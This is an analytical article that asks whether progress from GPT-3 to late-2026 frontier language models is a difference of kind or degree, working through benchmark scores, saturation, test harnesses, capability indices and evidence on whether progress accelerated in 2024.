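# From GPT-3 to today's frontier models: is the difference in benchmark performance one of kind or of degree?

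## What is being compared, and what would count as a qualitative difference

In May 2020, OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model (a computer program that produces text). It attracted attention because one program could translate, answer trivia questions and write plausible news articles without separate training for each task. The strongest language models of late 2026 also write and run software, search the internet and work through long tasks step by step. People disagree about whether these models are much better versions of GPT-3 or something different in kind. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because people compare different models, use scores from tests that cannot show the difference, or mean different things by "qualitative".

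### GPT-3, the model of 2020

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a short word or a fragment of a longer one. During training, the model predicts the next token in real documents, and an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, to make the actual next token more probable. To write, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats.

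GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its general design. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that it was trained on 300 billion tokens. Filtered pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, made up 60% of the training data. A second collection of web pages supplied 22%, two collections of books 8% each, and English Wikipedia 3%. The model could take in at most 2,048 tokens at a time, roughly 1,500 English words.

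GPT-3 was not trained to carry out requests. Given the line "Translate this sentence into French", it might well produce another exercise from a language textbook, because such lines are often followed by more exercises on the web. Brown and colleagues addressed this with few-shot prompting. They put solved examples into the input, usually between 10 and 100, followed by one unsolved case, and the model continued the pattern without any change to its parameters.

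The effect is easy to see on LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage. The passage doesn't indicate that exactly one word is missing, so a plain language model gives some probability to longer continuations that also make sense. When Brown and colleagues added examples in a fill-in-the-blank format, accuracy went from 76% to 86%. On multiple-choice tests, the testers compared the probabilities GPT-3 gave to the options and took the most probable as its choice, so it did not have to write an answer.

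### Frontier models in late 2026

A frontier model is one of the most capable models available at a given date. Developers still begin by training today's frontier models to predict the next token in a very large body of text, then train them further. Instruction training uses sample answers and human ratings to make a model carry out requests. Reasoning training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the procedure strengthens whatever led to correct answers. A model trained this way writes out long intermediate steps before it answers. Developers also connect the model to tools such as a search engine or a computer's command line, and let it issue commands repeatedly, receiving each result before it issues the next command. Experiments are needed to determine how much of the gain in scores comes from each addition.

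These additions make it harder to attribute a score to the model alone. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) follows OpenAI's models across the generations and concludes that the model and the deployed system are no longer easy to separate. GPT-5, for instance, consisted of a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that sent each request to one of them.

The top of the ranking changes within weeks. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counted twelve new models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between 7 October and 18 November 2026. The main contenders are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (9 November), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (10 November) and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (17 November); the dates are from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Fable 5.2 took first place with a score of 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of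 several tests, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra and claimed a 5.5-point lead over Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026) cautioned that OpenAI had chosen the conditions and that the figure for Fable 5.2 left out nine tasks. A scoreboard of 26 November in the newsletter *AI* (Parekh, 2026) had Anthropic and OpenAI level. This evidence does not support naming a single leader, and the choice between them hardly matters for a comparison with GPT-3.

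Unlike GPT-3, Fable 5.2 accepts images as well as text and can take a million tokens at once. TecAdmin notes that users cannot switch off its reasoning. A tester therefore cannot run the two models under the same conditions.

### How tests measure models

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, one of the best known, has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects, and the score is the percentage of correct answers. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%, which is called the chance level. A model that scores 40% is only 15 points above chance.

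A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, gives the example of two OpenAI reasoning models from 2025: o3 scored 93% on MMLU, and o4-mini scored 99% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. A later model can gain at most about 7 points on MMLU and 1 point on HumanEval, however much better it is. The highest achievable score may be below 100%, because some benchmarks have errors in their answer keys.

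Most tests easy enough to measure GPT-3 tell us little about the models of 2026, and GPT-3 scores zero on most tests hard enough for those models. Models that both score zero can also differ greatly in ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable. These limits are the main reason the comparison needs several types of evidence.

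Scores also depend on the harness, the software around the model during a test: the prompt, the tools, the memory and the number of attempts. The two LAMBADA figures above, for example, come from the same model and the same set of passages. A score therefore describes a model in a particular harness. METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gave most of the models it tested the same simple program for running commands on a computer. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 seemed to struggle with tools in that program, so METR ran it in a different one (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*).

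### Which GPT-3?

OpenAI withdrew the original GPT-3 from its API in January 2024, so later studies have had to rely on old scores or test a substitute. "GPT-3" refers to at least three different models in the evidence.

Papers from 2020 and 2021 tested the original GPT-3, which OpenAI sold as davinci. This is the right starting point for measuring how far models have come since 2020, but the testers were new to prompting. If better prompts would have raised GPT-3's scores, comparing those early scores with results from the polished harnesses of 2026 overstates the difference between the models.

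Ho and colleagues, who combined many benchmarks into a statistical scale, used text-davinci-001. Calling this model GPT-3 is defensible, because Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models* lists it under GPT-3 and its successors, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, under GPT-3.5. But text-davinci-001 came later than the original GPT-3 and could follow instructions. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* dates that change to 2021 and describes the original as barely able to follow instructions.

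A comparison that starts from text-davinci-001 omits any gains from that model's instruction training, so it understates the improvement since the 2020 model. The understatement is probably larger on tests that give only instructions than on tests that include solved examples in the prompt. Data on early models are also sparse. Ho and colleagues restrict their main analysis to models from 2023 onwards and include GPT-3 only in an appendix that adds about a hundred earlier scores.

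METR used davinci-002 as a substitute because, Kwa and colleagues explain, the original GPT-3 was no longer available and OpenAI advertised davinci-002 as equivalent in performance. They plotted its result at GPT-3's release date in 2020. OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* lists davinci-002 among its "new base GPT-3 models", as the replacement for both davinci and a smaller relative, curie. Like the original, it is a base model, without instruction training that could raise its score. It is hard to check now whether it is really as strong as the original. If it is stronger, METR's chart shows too high a score for 2020 and makes progress since then look slower than it was; if it is weaker, the chart makes progress look faster.

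The harness probably matters more than the substitution. Davinci-002 scored zero on all of METR's tasks that take a person a minute or more. Those tasks require the model to issue commands in a set format, and Kwa and colleagues reproduce a run in which davinci-002 got the format wrong even after a reminder that spelled it out. The zero therefore reflects failures both at the work itself and at operating the harness. It fairly measures how useful the model was as an independent worker, but understates how much it could contribute to the work. METR's shortest tasks slightly favour the model because some are multiple-choice questions with a 25% chance of a correct guess, though Kwa and colleagues judged that this did not meaningfully affect their results.

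### Four senses of "qualitative"

When people call the change since GPT-3 qualitative, they may be making any of four claims, and different observations bear on each.

| Sense | What would confirm it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A break in the trend | Progress jumps or changes speed at some date, on several scales and sets of tests | One steady trend fits GPT-3, its successors and today's models |
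| New kinds of task | GPT-3 stays at zero or at chance level however testers prompt it, and newer models usually succeed | GPT-3 manages easier versions some of the time, or a better harness lifts it off zero |
| A different mechanism | Newer models reach answers by a process GPT-3 lacked, and lose their advantage when testers block it | The same prompts or the same practice bring a GPT-3-type model up to the newer model's level |
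| A changed pattern compared with people's | The tasks that are hard for newer models resemble the tasks that are hard for people more closely, or less closely, than GPT-3's did | The order of difficulty stays the same and newer models simply get further along it |

A break in the trend is the easiest of these to define numerically. Ho and colleagues fit one straight line to estimated capability before a certain date and another after it, with the date estimated from the data. They count a change as an acceleration if the second slope is at least twice the first. When they tested the method on simulated data with a constant rate of progress, it falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, so a single detected acceleration is weak evidence that the trend changed.

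How abrupt progress looks also depends on the chart's scale. A quantity that doubles every seven months gives a straight line on a logarithmic axis and an ever steeper curve on a linear one. Later points show a break only if they depart from the curve set by the earlier ones, however steep that curve is.

A qualitative difference could mean that newer models do new kinds of task, but it is hard to decide what counts as a new kind. A thousand-line program might be a new achievement or just a longer version of a ten-line one. Obsolete uses this sense when it treats instruction-following as a threshold, because models that could act on a plain request made ChatGPT and its mass public possible, a bigger change than a few extra points on a test. The claim is strongest where GPT-3 still scores zero after a serious attempt to help it. METR's zeros on longer tasks do not quite meet that standard,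 given the trouble with the command format.

How the models perform tasks was already uncertain with GPT-3. Brown and colleagues did not claim to know whether it learned a task from the examples in its input or recognised one from its training. Reasoning models still produce one token after another, as GPT-3 did, but the process looks different over a whole answer because pages of intermediate work and the output of tools feed into the final result. Afridi and colleagues use "reasoning model" only as a name for a product feature and take no position on whether such a system truly thinks. They also find that OpenAI has published less technical detail about its newer models, so outside researchers have to infer how they work mostly from behaviour.

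The pattern of success and failure can change while the total score stays the same, since two test-takers who each score 70% may miss different questions. METR saw something similar when it gave a few real repair jobs from its own software to outside contractors and to AI models from 2024. Both did much worse than METR's own engineers, but the contractors often did not know the tools, while the models knew them well and had trouble finding their way around the larger codebase. A single score would have hidden this difference. Evidence on this fourth sense therefore requires task-by-task results from people and models attempting the same tasks.

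A difference can be qualitative in one of these senses but not in another, so a change can be both incremental and qualitative. Water heated on a steady flame warms evenly until it reaches 100 °C, where it boils and becomes steam. A chart of the heat supplied shows no break at that point, yet the steam can drive an engine, which hot water in a pan cannot do. Its molecules are the same as before.

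Test scores can behave in a similar way even when nothing boils. In the formula that Ho and colleagues use, a model's score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, α sets how sharply scores respond to the gap between them, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Take α = 3 and let capability rise by exactly one unit a year, starting two units below the difficulty of the test. These numbers are invented, but the shape is general. The score is 0.2% in the first year, 5% in the second, 50% in the third and 95% in the fourth. Anyone who watched only this test would report a breakthrough, although capability rose by the same amount every year. With water, physicists can point to a change of state at the boiling point; the formula contains nothing of the kind. A leap from near zero to near the maximum is thus some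 evidence that models can now do tasks they could not do before. It does not by itself show that progress left its trend or that the mechanism changed.

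## The same tests taken by GPT-3 and by its successors

Few benchmarks have both a published GPT-3 score and scores for much later models. The table lists seven with a published GPT-3 score. GPT-3's scores on LAMBADA, TriviaQA and SuperGLUE come from the 2020 paper by Brown and colleagues, and the other four from the papers that introduced those tests. A dash marks a missing figure. Testers tend to stop running a benchmark once it is saturated, so some of the latest scores are several years old.

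| Test | GPT-3, and how it took the test | GPT-4 | Latest score found | Chance level | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 86.4%, few-shot | — | 86.6% (GLaM, 2021) | near 0% | — |
| TriviaQA (trivia from memory) | 71.2%, few-shot | — | 75.8% (GLaM, 2021) | near 0% | — |
| SuperGLUE (eight language tasks) | 71.8, with 32 examples per task | — | 89.0 (best system trained for the test, 2020) | differs by task | about level with the best trained systems |
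| MMLU (school and university subjects) | 43.9%, with up to five examples | 86.4% | 93% (o3, 2025) | 25% | 34.5% for non-specialists, about 89.8% for experts |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | on a chart only, after extra training | 92.0% | 95.7% (GPT-4 Turbo, 2023) | near 0% | a bright middle-school student should solve all |
| MATH (competition problems) | 5.2%, few-shot | 52.9% | 73.4% (GPT-4 Turbo, 2024) | near 0% | 40% to 90% |
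| HumanEval (short programs) | 0%, one attempt, no examples | 67.0% | 99% (o4-mini, 2025) | 0% | — |

### Where GPT-3 stood in 2020 and 2021

GPT-3 was already good at LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Google's GLaM, a model from late 2021, beat it by only 0.2 points on LAMBADA but by 4.6 points on TriviaQA, according to *GLaM* (2021). Some LAMBADA passages have more than one sensible last word, so even a perfect reader would probably score below 100%.

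GPT-3's SuperGLUE average combines very uneven results. It scored 92.0% on a task about causes and effects, but only 49.4% on judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, where guessing earns 50%. Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings of the word-meaning task, and none helped. BERT-Large, a much smaller and older model, scored 69.6% on it after training on the test's own examples, so GPT-3's low score may not mean that this kind of task was beyond its reach.

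GSM8K consists of word problems that take between two and eight steps of basic arithmetic. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 further on about 7,500 problems with written solutions, rather than relying on a prompt, and used a calculator for the arithmetic. GPT-4 scored 92.0% with a prompt, but OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) discloses that its training text included part of the GSM8K training set. Both models had therefore been trained on GSM8K problems, though in different ways, so their scores are only loosely comparable.

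Model size does not explain the improvement on GSM8K. A smaller version of GPT-3, with six billion parameters, solved 20.6% of the problems after Cobbe and colleagues trained it. In *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, Kaliaperumal (2026) reports that Qwen2.5, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 58 out of 100 of the problems with four worked examples in the prompt. Greater exposure to such problems in training may be part of the reason.

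MATH is much harder. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, gave 20 of its problems to six university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics got 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. GPT-3 scored 5.2% on the full test. GPT-2, with about a hundredth of the parameters, scored 6.9% after extra training on mathematics. The original GPT-4 scored 52.9%, according to *ChatGLM* (2024).

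In 2021, larger models alone seemed unlikely to achieve such a rise. Hendrycks and colleagues calculated that, if scores kept rising by the same number of points for each tenfold increase in parameters, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40% on MATH. That is more than 10²³ times as many as GPT-3 had. Cobbe and colleagues similarly estimated that reaching 80% on GSM8K would take 10¹⁶ parameters. By March 2023, GPT-4 had exceeded both scores.

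This is weak evidence of a break in the trend, because both estimates assumed that only the size of the model would change. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves expected that progress on MATH would need new algorithms. They also drew a straight line through scores close to zero, where the S-shaped curve is still flat, and such a line badly underestimates later scores.

HumanEval is the only test in the table on which GPT-3 scored zero. It has 164 programming problems, such as writing a function that adds one to every number in a list, and a program counts as correct only if it passes a set of automatic checks. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) report 0% for GPT-3 in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. In their chart, however, the zero is for a GPT model with 12 billion parameters, not 175 billion, although they add that all the GPT models scored near 0%.

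HumanEval therefore comes closest to showing that later models can do a new kind of task. Yet GPT-J, with only six billion parameters, solved 11.4% of the problems, and its training text included some computer code. The 12-billion-parameter GPT model solved 28.8% after Chen and colleagues trained it further on public code. Like GPT-3, all these models work by predicting the next token. GPT-3's weakness on HumanEval probably came more from a lack of training on code than from its mechanism.

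### How large each step on MMLU was

MMLU has the longest run of published scores. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% overall when given up to five solved questions before each new one. Its scores ranged from 69% in US foreign policy to 26% in college chemistry. Without the solved questions, it scored about 37.7% overall. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and o1, OpenAI's reasoning model of December 2024, scored 91.8%.

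The arithmetic below uses those three overall scores and measures the same two improvements in five ways.

| Measure | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | +42.5 | +5.4 |
| Share of answers known, allowing for guesses | 25% to 82% | 82% to 89% |
| Wrong answers | 56.1% to 13.6% (4.1 times fewer) | 13.6% to 8.2% (1.7 times fewer) |
| Odds of a right answer | 0.78 to 6.4 (8.1 times higher) | 6.4 to 11.2 (1.8 times higher) |
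| Odds of knowing the answer, allowing for guesses | 0.34 to 4.5 (13.4 times higher) | 4.5 to 8.1 (1.8 times higher) |

To allow for guesses, suppose that a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest at random. It gets a quarter of its guesses right, so

score = k + (1 − k)/4, which gives k = (score − 25%)/75%.

GPT-3's 43.9% then corresponds to knowing about 25% of the answers. This is a simplification, since a model can rule out one option without knowing which of the others is right. But it shows how much a multiple-choice score can overstate a weak model's knowledge.

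Odds are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. They are useful near the top of the scale, where a gain of a few points can remove a large part of the remaining errors. In the S-shaped formula from Ho and colleagues, the logarithm of the odds equals α(C − D), so equal gains in capability multiply the odds by the same factor. The gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was 7.9 times the gain from GPT-4 to o1 in percentage points, but 3.7 times in log odds, or 4.4 times after allowing for guesses.

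GPT-4 came 34 months after GPT-3, and o1 came 21 months after GPT-4. Per year, the odds of a right answer grew by a factor of about 2.1 before GPT-4 and 1.4 afterwards. Progress on this test slowed by all these measures, but the slowdown is much smaller when measured in odds than in raw points.

Even that slowdown may be partly due to errors in the answer key. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of the questions have faulty answers, so a perfect model could score only 95%. Measured against that ceiling, the odds grow by a factor of 2.4 a year before GPT-4 and 1.8 a year afterwards, so the faulty answers would account for much of the apparent slowdown.

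Testing conditions also changed. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 wrote out intermediate steps before answering, while GPT-3 had to produce a letter at once, so some of o1's gain may come from the extra work it could do on each question. The comparison with people is also less certain than it looks, because the expert level of 89.8% is an estimate. Hendrycks and colleagues based it on the scores of top exam candidates and made educated guesses for subjects that lacked such data.

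The gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4 looks less abrupt when other models are included. DeepMind's Gopher scored 60.0%, and its successor Chinchilla scored 67.6% in March 2022, according to *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). GPT-3.5 scored 70.0%. Chinchilla's score passed the 63.4% that experts had forecast for June 2023, so progress was faster than expected, but it was spread across several models.

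A flat MMLU score can also hide progress in other subjects. *ChatGLM* reports that between the original GPT-4 and the GPT-4 Turbo of April 2024, scores rose by 0.3 points on MMLU, 20.5 on MATH and 21.2 on HumanEval. Saturation explains only part of the small MMLU gain, since o1 later scored at least five points higher. GPT-4's successors seem to have improved much more at mathematics and programming than at the kinds of questions in MMLU.

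### Comparing the steps to GPT-4 and to GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Obsolete rejects a popular account that AI progress was stalling. MMLU alone would seem to support that account, because GPT-4 had left at most 13.6 points to gain and no later model could repeat the 42.5-point rise from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

Epoch AI therefore compared the steps on different tests. For each period, it chose benchmarks that the AI community cited widely at the time, especially those on which the earlier model had struggled, and subtracted the earlier model's score from the later one's. Epoch found dramatic improvements in both periods. It had little choice but to change tests, because before GPT-5 appeared, models had already saturated most of the benchmarks that gave useful scores for GPT-3.

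GPQA is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The original GPT-4 scored 35.7% on it in the *ChatGLM* comparison, and Epoch AI lists GPT-5 at 86% on a subset called GPQA Diamond. If the two figures cover the same questions, the score rose by about 50 percentage points, more than it rose from GPT-3 to GPT-4 on MMLU, and the odds of a right answer rose about elevenfold.

That does not make the two steps equal. Choosing tests on which the earlier model struggled guarantees that the later one has plenty of room to improve. A benchmark is also more likely to attract attention if models are making progress on it, so this method will tend to find large gains in any period of fairly rapid progress. It provides good evidence against the claim that GPT-5 barely improved on GPT-4, but it doesn't show whether progress sped up or slowed down.

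Epoch AI acknowledges that its method is naive and its choice of benchmarks subjective, and that going from 90% to 95% may be harder than going from 50% to 55%. It also lacked results for the original March 2023 GPT-4 on some tests. It used a June 2023 version for GPQA Diamond and the hardest MATH problems, and GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024 for problems in the style of a US mathematics competition. These later versions were probably stronger, so Epoch treats the gains it measured as a loose lower bound.

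### One fixed test over four releases

Giving every model the same test avoids the problem of changing benchmarks. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) does this with 615 questions from 238 business-school cases. In one question, the model must value a luxury carmaker, and in another it must advise whether a hospital should promote a brilliant doctor who works badly with colleagues. The researchers turned each instructor's solution into a checklist, and a language model graded the answers against it. Three trained people graded some of the answers separately, without seeing the automatic scores.

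With partial credit, the average score rose from 63.9% for GPT-4 Turbo to 80.7% for GPT-4.1, 84.9% for GPT-5 and 87.2% for GPT-5.4. The share of complete answers, which meet every item on the checklist, rose from 13.2% to 47.6% over the same four releases. Both results come from the same answers, but the partial-credit scores suggest that a fairly good model became better, while the share of complete answers suggests that a model which rarely met the whole checklist now does so almost half the time.

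The checklists average about 14 items, and a single miss makes an answer incomplete. If each model met each item independently, with a probability equal to its partial-credit score, about 0.2% of GPT-4 Turbo's answers and 15% of GPT-5.4's would be complete. The actual shares are much higher, probably because a model's misses cluster in certain questions. But the calculation shows how a moderate improvement on each part of a task can greatly increase the share of tasks finished.

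Which kind of question showed the larger gain depends on the scoring method. Under partial credit, scores rose by 29.0 points on numerical questions and 20.8 on non-numerical ones. Under complete-answer scoring, they rose by 30.4 points on numerical questions and 36.2 on non-numerical ones. Both sets of figures support Patel and colleagues' conclusion that the improvement was broad and not confined to calculation.

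Progress was uneven. GPT-4.1 brought 16.8 of the 23.3 points gained under partial credit, while the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 added only 2.3 points under partial credit and 1.1 points in complete answers. Patel and colleagues say slower gains are to be expected as scores approach the ceiling. That explanation fits the partial-credit score of 87%, but it fits the score for complete answers less well, because more than half of the answers were still missing something. The practical ceiling may be well below 100%, though, because a good answer to an open question need not contain everything in the instructor's solution.

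Claude Fable 5, a much larger model that Anthropic released later, did no better than Claude Sonnet 4.6. It scored 88.0% with partial credit against Sonnet's 88.4%, and its small lead in complete answers was within the margin of error. Models made large gains on other tests from the same period, so the slowdown may be specific to this kind of work or to this way of grading it. For example, the checklists do not penalise false statements outside their items, so greater accuracy there would not raise a model's score.

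The study starts with GPT-4 Turbo, so it measures only the later part of the change since GPT-3. GPT-3 could hardly have taken the test in this form, because each prompt contains a full case and many cases would not fit in its context window of 2,048 tokens.

### Why new tests replaced the old ones

Researchers were replacing saturated tests before GPT-3 appeared. GLUE, a 2018 collection of language tasks, lasted about a year before models passed the human score, and its harder replacement, SuperGLUE, lasted no longer. *Plotting Progress in AI* (Contextual AI, 2023) describes how researchers responded with much harder benchmarks. After GPT-3, they also began to test models with few or no examples instead of training them for each test. Scores then rose slightly more slowly, but the newer benchmarks also soon neared saturation.

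Kaliaperumal estimates that MMLU remained useful for roughly four years. SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can repair real software, seems likely to last about two. Scores on it rose from 49% in October 2024 to 97% in July 2026, and Kaliaperumal estimates that the odds of success grew by a factor of 5.8 a year. On MMLU, the odds grew by a factor of only 2.1 a year between GPT-3 and GPT-4. This difference does not prove that progress accelerated, because tests differ in how sharply their scores respond to capability. The SWE-bench Verified scores also mix results from the models' developers with independent ones.

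FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam are among the newest tests. FrontierMath's hardest level, Tier 4, contains research-level mathematics problems. Humanity's Last Exam has difficult expert questions from many academic fields. The table gives scores from Epoch AI, which lists a corrected edition of FrontierMath separately from the old one.

| Test | Google model of June 2025 | GPT-5, August 2025 | Best score by late 2026 |
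|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4, corrected edition | 0% | 22% | 100% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 22% | 25% | 55% |

Scores on Tier 4 went from barely measurable to saturated in little more than a year. Humanity's Last Exam still separates the best models, so frontier models do not score near the maximum on every test. The choice of test matters a lot, because GPT-5 scored almost the same on both, but the best models have since solved every problem in Tier 4 and only a little over half of those in Humanity's Last Exam.

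GPT-3 has no score on either test, because both appeared after OpenAI had withdrawn the original model. A score would have been of little use anyway. GPT-3 solved about one in twenty of the much easier MATH problems, so it would almost certainly have scored zero on Tier 4, as the Google model of June 2025 did. On Humanity's Last Exam, it might have earned a few points by guessing, because some of the questions are multiple-choice.

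When the earlier model scores zero, the improvement can't be measured as a ratio of odds, because the ratio is infinite whether that model was close to solving the problems or nowhere near. FrontierMath can show that the models of 2026 solve problems GPT-3 could not, but estimating how far apart the models are requires intermediate models that took both the older and the newer tests.

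## Scales that join different tests: capability indices and task length

When the same model has taken an old test and a new one, its two scores indicate how much harder the new test is. Ho and colleagues used many such comparisons to place 179 models on one capability scale. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* instead measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long skilled people need for them. Both scales extend back to GPT-3, but there is little evidence for models that early.

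### How overlapping tests link models

The method predicts every model's score on every benchmark with the S-shaped curve introduced earlier, score = σ(α(C − D)). A model scores 50% when its capability C equals the benchmark's difficulty D. The slope α is low when a benchmark mixes easy and hard questions, because scores then rise gradually as models improve.

An example with invented scores shows how a model that took two tests can link them. Suppose both tests have a slope of 1. Model A scores 50% on an old test, so its capability equals that test's difficulty, which we can set to 0. Model M scores 88% on the old test, so its capability is 2. M scores 12% on a new test, so that test's difficulty is 2 units above M's capability, at 4. Model B scores 50% on the new test, so its capability is also 4. A and B never took the same test, but they are 4 units apart, and the formula predicts that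 A would score about 2% on the new test.

The distance between A and B depends heavily on M's scores. If M had scored 95% on the old test instead of 88%, the distance would have been almost 5 units. Near the top and bottom of the curve, a few percentage points correspond to a large difference in capability, so a better prompt or a few errors in the answer key can change the result.

Real scores never fit together this neatly, so Ho and colleagues estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, choosing the values that brought predicted scores closest to actual ones. They had 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of what they would have had if every model had been run on every benchmark. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own consistent test runs and the rest from outside sources, which often used different harnesses. Ho and colleagues left out models with three or fewer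 scores because these were too weakly connected to the others.

The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set both by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense language understanding, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They did not use release dates or the computing power behind each model, so if capability rises steadily over time, that pattern comes from the scores and not from an assumption that progress is steady.

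### The distances between GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5

On this scale, the GPT-3 stand-in has a capability of 1.01, GPT-4 has 1.62 and GPT-5 has 2.61. The improvement was about 0.6 units from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and about 1 unit from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Many people had the opposite impression when GPT-5 came out. Ho and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 seemed less impressive because OpenAI had released several notable models in between, such as GPT-4o and o3. They also warn that their estimates for early models are especially unreliable because the data are sparse.

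The warning matters because the same method gives different relative gaps between models when the data differ. Epoch AI uses the method for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. In an edition that includes older models, InstructGPT, an instruction-trained version of GPT-3, has 104.6 points and GPT-4 has 125.8. The gap from InstructGPT to GPT-4 is then about 21 points, nearly equal to the gap of about 24 points from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

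InstructGPT's confidence interval runs from 80 to 112 points, which puts GPT-4 between 14 and 46 points ahead of it. The upper figure is nearly twice the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5, while the lower figure is less than that distance. The index therefore does not show which improvement was larger, but it is evidence against the view that GPT-5 was only a minor advance on GPT-4.

Multiple-choice tests may also distort the lower end of the scale. The formula lets scores fall to 0%, but random guessing scores higher than that on average. Ho and colleagues mention this chance level but leave it out of their main formula. A weak model's lucky guesses can therefore count as capability, which may place GPT-3 too high and make its distance from GPT-4 too small.

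### Whether progress sped up in 2024

Ho and colleagues also looked for a change in the trend's slope and found that April 2024 fit best. The best models gained 0.35 units a year before then and 0.69 afterwards. That is 1.95 times as fast, just under the twofold increase they required to call it an acceleration. When they added the sparse data from before 2023, the ratio fell to about 1.7. In simulations, the method's false-alarm rate averaged 38% and ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on how noisy the data were and how long a period they covered.

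Epoch AI repeated the test on its index, using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It compared a single straight line with two joined lines through the 17 models that had set a new record. The best fit put the join at 8 April 2024, when progress sped up from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. Epoch then resampled the data 2,000 times to check how much the result depended on particular models. The joined lines did better in about 90% of the samples by one standard criterion and 80% by another, both of which penalise the extra complexity. In a similar check, the 90% interval for the speed-up was 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold.

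This is fairly good evidence that a single straight line does not fit the whole period, though it rests on only 17 records. The data begin after GPT-3's release, so they cannot show whether GPT-3 was on the earlier trend.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) made a broader comparison and reached a similar conclusion. It fitted several types of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data held back from the fitting. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributes to reasoning models.

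The timing seems to contradict that explanation. OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, five months after the estimated break. Epoch's 90% interval for the date of the break ends in August 2024, before either model was available. An online post, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, raises the same problem for METR's measurements. In those measurements, the faster growth begins around February or March 2024, and several models that do not write out their reasoning are on the faster trend.

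But fitting two lines that have to meet can date the break too early. If reasoning models brought a sudden jump followed by faster growth, the lines cannot reproduce the jump, so the best fit bends before it happens. A later analysis by Epoch AI, with data up to 1 September 2026, fits reasoning models and other models separately. Record-setting reasoning models gained 14 points a year, against 6 for other models. On the day o1-mini appeared, the line for reasoning models was already 4.7 points above the line for the others. The two lines cross in early February 2024 if extended backwards. An estimated break in April is therefore compatible with a change that happened in September.

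Reasoning models still do not seem to explain all of it. The best score among non-reasoning models rose by an average of 6 points a year, but the gains were uneven. It rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11 points in the year to GPT-4.5. GPT-4 may have been so far ahead that competitors needed a year to catch up, or developers may have found better ways to train non-reasoning models during 2024. The margins of error on these scores are several points wide, so the contrast is only suggestive.

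Since September 2024, the record on Epoch's index has risen along a straight line. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, reached 162.5 points, close to the 162 that the line gives for that date. The data are more consistent with a single change of pace than with continuing acceleration.

Unreleased models may be improving faster than this. According to Globaia, METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. The estimate used Anthropic's own version of the index and included models the company had not released. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal. Until outsiders can test those models, the estimate is weaker evidence than the public scores.

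### Why the shape of the trend depends on the scale

Capability has no natural unit, unlike length or weight. Suppose someone replaces C with a new quantity K = eᶜ and changes the formula to match:

score = σ(α(ln K − D)).

This version predicts exactly the same scores. But if C rises by 0.55 units a year, the average rate Ho and colleagues found for the best models since 2023, K grows by 73% a year. Progress is therefore steady when measured by C but accelerating when measured by K, and benchmark results cannot show which scale is right.

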